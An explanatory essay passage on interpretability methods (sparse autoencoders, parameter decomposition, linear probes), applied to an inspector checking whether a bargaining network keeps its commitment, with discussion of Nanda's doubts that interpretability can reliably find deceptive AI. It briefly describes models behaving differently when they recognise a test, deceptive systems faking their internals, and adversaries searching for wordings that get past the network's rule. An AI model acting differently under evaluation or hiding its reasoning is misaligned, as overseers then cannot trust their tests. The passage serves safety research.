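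A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda cites Anthropic's work on this problem in Claude Sonnet, where simply steering the activations worked better than complex methods. His team at Google DeepMind has since given up on understanding a model completely and works on problems where it can check its progress. If the bargaining network can tell that an offer comes from an inspector, her 1,300 rejections are weak evidence of how it behaves in real negotiations. She could look for a direction that separates test messages from real ones, suppress it, and send the low offers again.

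### Splitting up the weights instead

An SAE describes a network's activations, but the computation is in its weights. Parameter decomposition tries to split those weights into parts. The approach began with *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025). *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) made it practical for somewhat larger networks, and *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) then applied it to an entire small language model, with four layers and 67 million parameters.

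Their method writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces plus a small remainder:

$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^{T}$$

Each piece reads one direction, $v_c$, and writes another, $u_c$. A second network estimates how important each piece is for each token. Training keeps the number of important pieces small. It also requires the output to stay nearly the same when any combination of the other pieces is fully or partly switched off. Part of the training searches for the combination that changes the output most.

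The words "any combination" matter because pieces can cancel each other. Suppose one piece adds 5 to the margin for rejection and another subtracts 5. Removing both changes nothing, so a weaker test might classify both as unimportant. Removing only one changes the margin by 5, so this method has to count both as important. That is close to what the inspector wants to know about overrides, because the method counts a piece that could change the decision even when another happens to cancel it.

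The method also seems to avoid feature splitting. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available pieces from half to four times that of their main decomposition, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. They also compared the pieces with transcoders, SAE-like dictionaries that predict a layer's output from its input. In a transcoder with about 4,000 latents, 57 percent had more than one match in a transcoder with 32,000. The corresponding figure for the pieces was 2.7 percent.

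But changing the seed still changes the pieces. The average cosine similarity between the direction a piece writes to and its nearest neighbour in another run was 0.48. For the direction it reads from, the average was 0.52. Ordinary transcoders reached 0.81, but transcoders trained on the network's final output, as the pieces are, reached only 0.44, so the training objective probably accounts for much of the difference. The cosine for a whole piece is the product of its reading and writing cosines, and averaged 0.28. Bushnaq and colleagues doubt that there is a single correct decomposition and think there may be a whole space of equally good ones, all faithful to the network's mechanisms.

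The guarantee about combinations is also incomplete. The researchers ran a search for the combination of supposedly unimportant pieces that would change the output probabilities most when switched off. On a scale where 0 means no change, the probabilities moved by 0.83 after 20 steps of searching and by 25 after 160 steps, when the output had nothing to do with the original. The researchers don't consider complete robustness desirable, because a description that included every piece that matters only in extremely rare cases would be far too long.

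That trade is sensible for most research, but less so for a commitment, because a proposer will look for the rare cases. However, a proposer can only send the network messages, not switch off pieces of it, so finding a damaging combination of switched-off pieces doesn't show that any message would have the same effect. Parameter decomposition gives the inspector a better question to ask about overrides, but no one has yet used it to answer that question for a network of useful size.

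### Finding a motive and ruling one out

If the inspector finds a latent for "accept when time is short", confirms its effect, and produces a message with a low offer that the network accepts, she has refuted the owner's claim. Her dictionary needn't be complete or reproducible, because anyone can send the same message and see the result. Supporting the claim is harder because she has to rule out every such message, and an SAE that is good enough to find one may be far from good enough for that.

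Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has been more hopeful about guarantees. He wrote that if people could look inside models, they might be able to block all jailbreaks systematically. Nanda used to believe that interpretability was a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards, but he argues against that view in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025). He grants that faking its internal processes seems much harder for a deceptive system than saying what people want to hear. But he argues that superposition and the errors of current tools already prevent confident conclusions, even if the system isn't trying to hide anything. He particularly doubts that inspectors can prove something is absent. An inspector who finds no circuit for deception can't easily tell whether she missed it, or whether she would need to understand 90 percent of the model or 99.99 percent to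 be sure.

Nanda's standard is perhaps a 99.9 percent chance of stopping a catastrophe, and he is mainly concerned with systems far more capable than people. He isn't certain, since research by future AI systems could change what is possible. He also thinks that behavioural tests alone fall short of this standard, so he recommends combining methods that fail in different ways. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he called himself a convert to linear probes and asked for a portfolio of methods that each add some confidence.

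A commenter on Nanda's essay suggested that someone who understands 99.9 percent of a model could run only that part and leave out whatever might be hiding in the rest. Others replied that explanations so far account for at most about 20 to 50 percent of even the tiny parts of a model they cover. An SAE's reconstruction can also carry unnoticed information, in the exact values of its latents or in latents whose descriptions are slightly inaccurate, so someone who runs only the reconstruction may still be running a program they don't fully understand.

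The owner of the bargaining network could apply the same idea more simply. A few lines of ordinary code could read the number of coins from a fixed field in the message and reject any offer below 40 before it reaches the network. The inspector could read those lines, as she had hoped to at the start. This works only when offers arrive as numbers. If proposers write "a bit over a third for you", the owner needs something to interpret the sentence, probably another neural network.

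How much doubt can remain before the commitment stops working depends on what the proposer knows. If he offers 5 coins instead of 40, he risks a sure 60 to get 95, which pays only if he thinks the chance of acceptance is above 60/95, or 63 percent. The inspector's verdict should easily deter a proposer who can only guess, but it won't deter one who has found a wording that works. If one low offer in 100,000 has such a wording, her 1,300 tests had a 1.3 percent chance of including one. A proposer with his own copy of the network can keep searching until he finds one.
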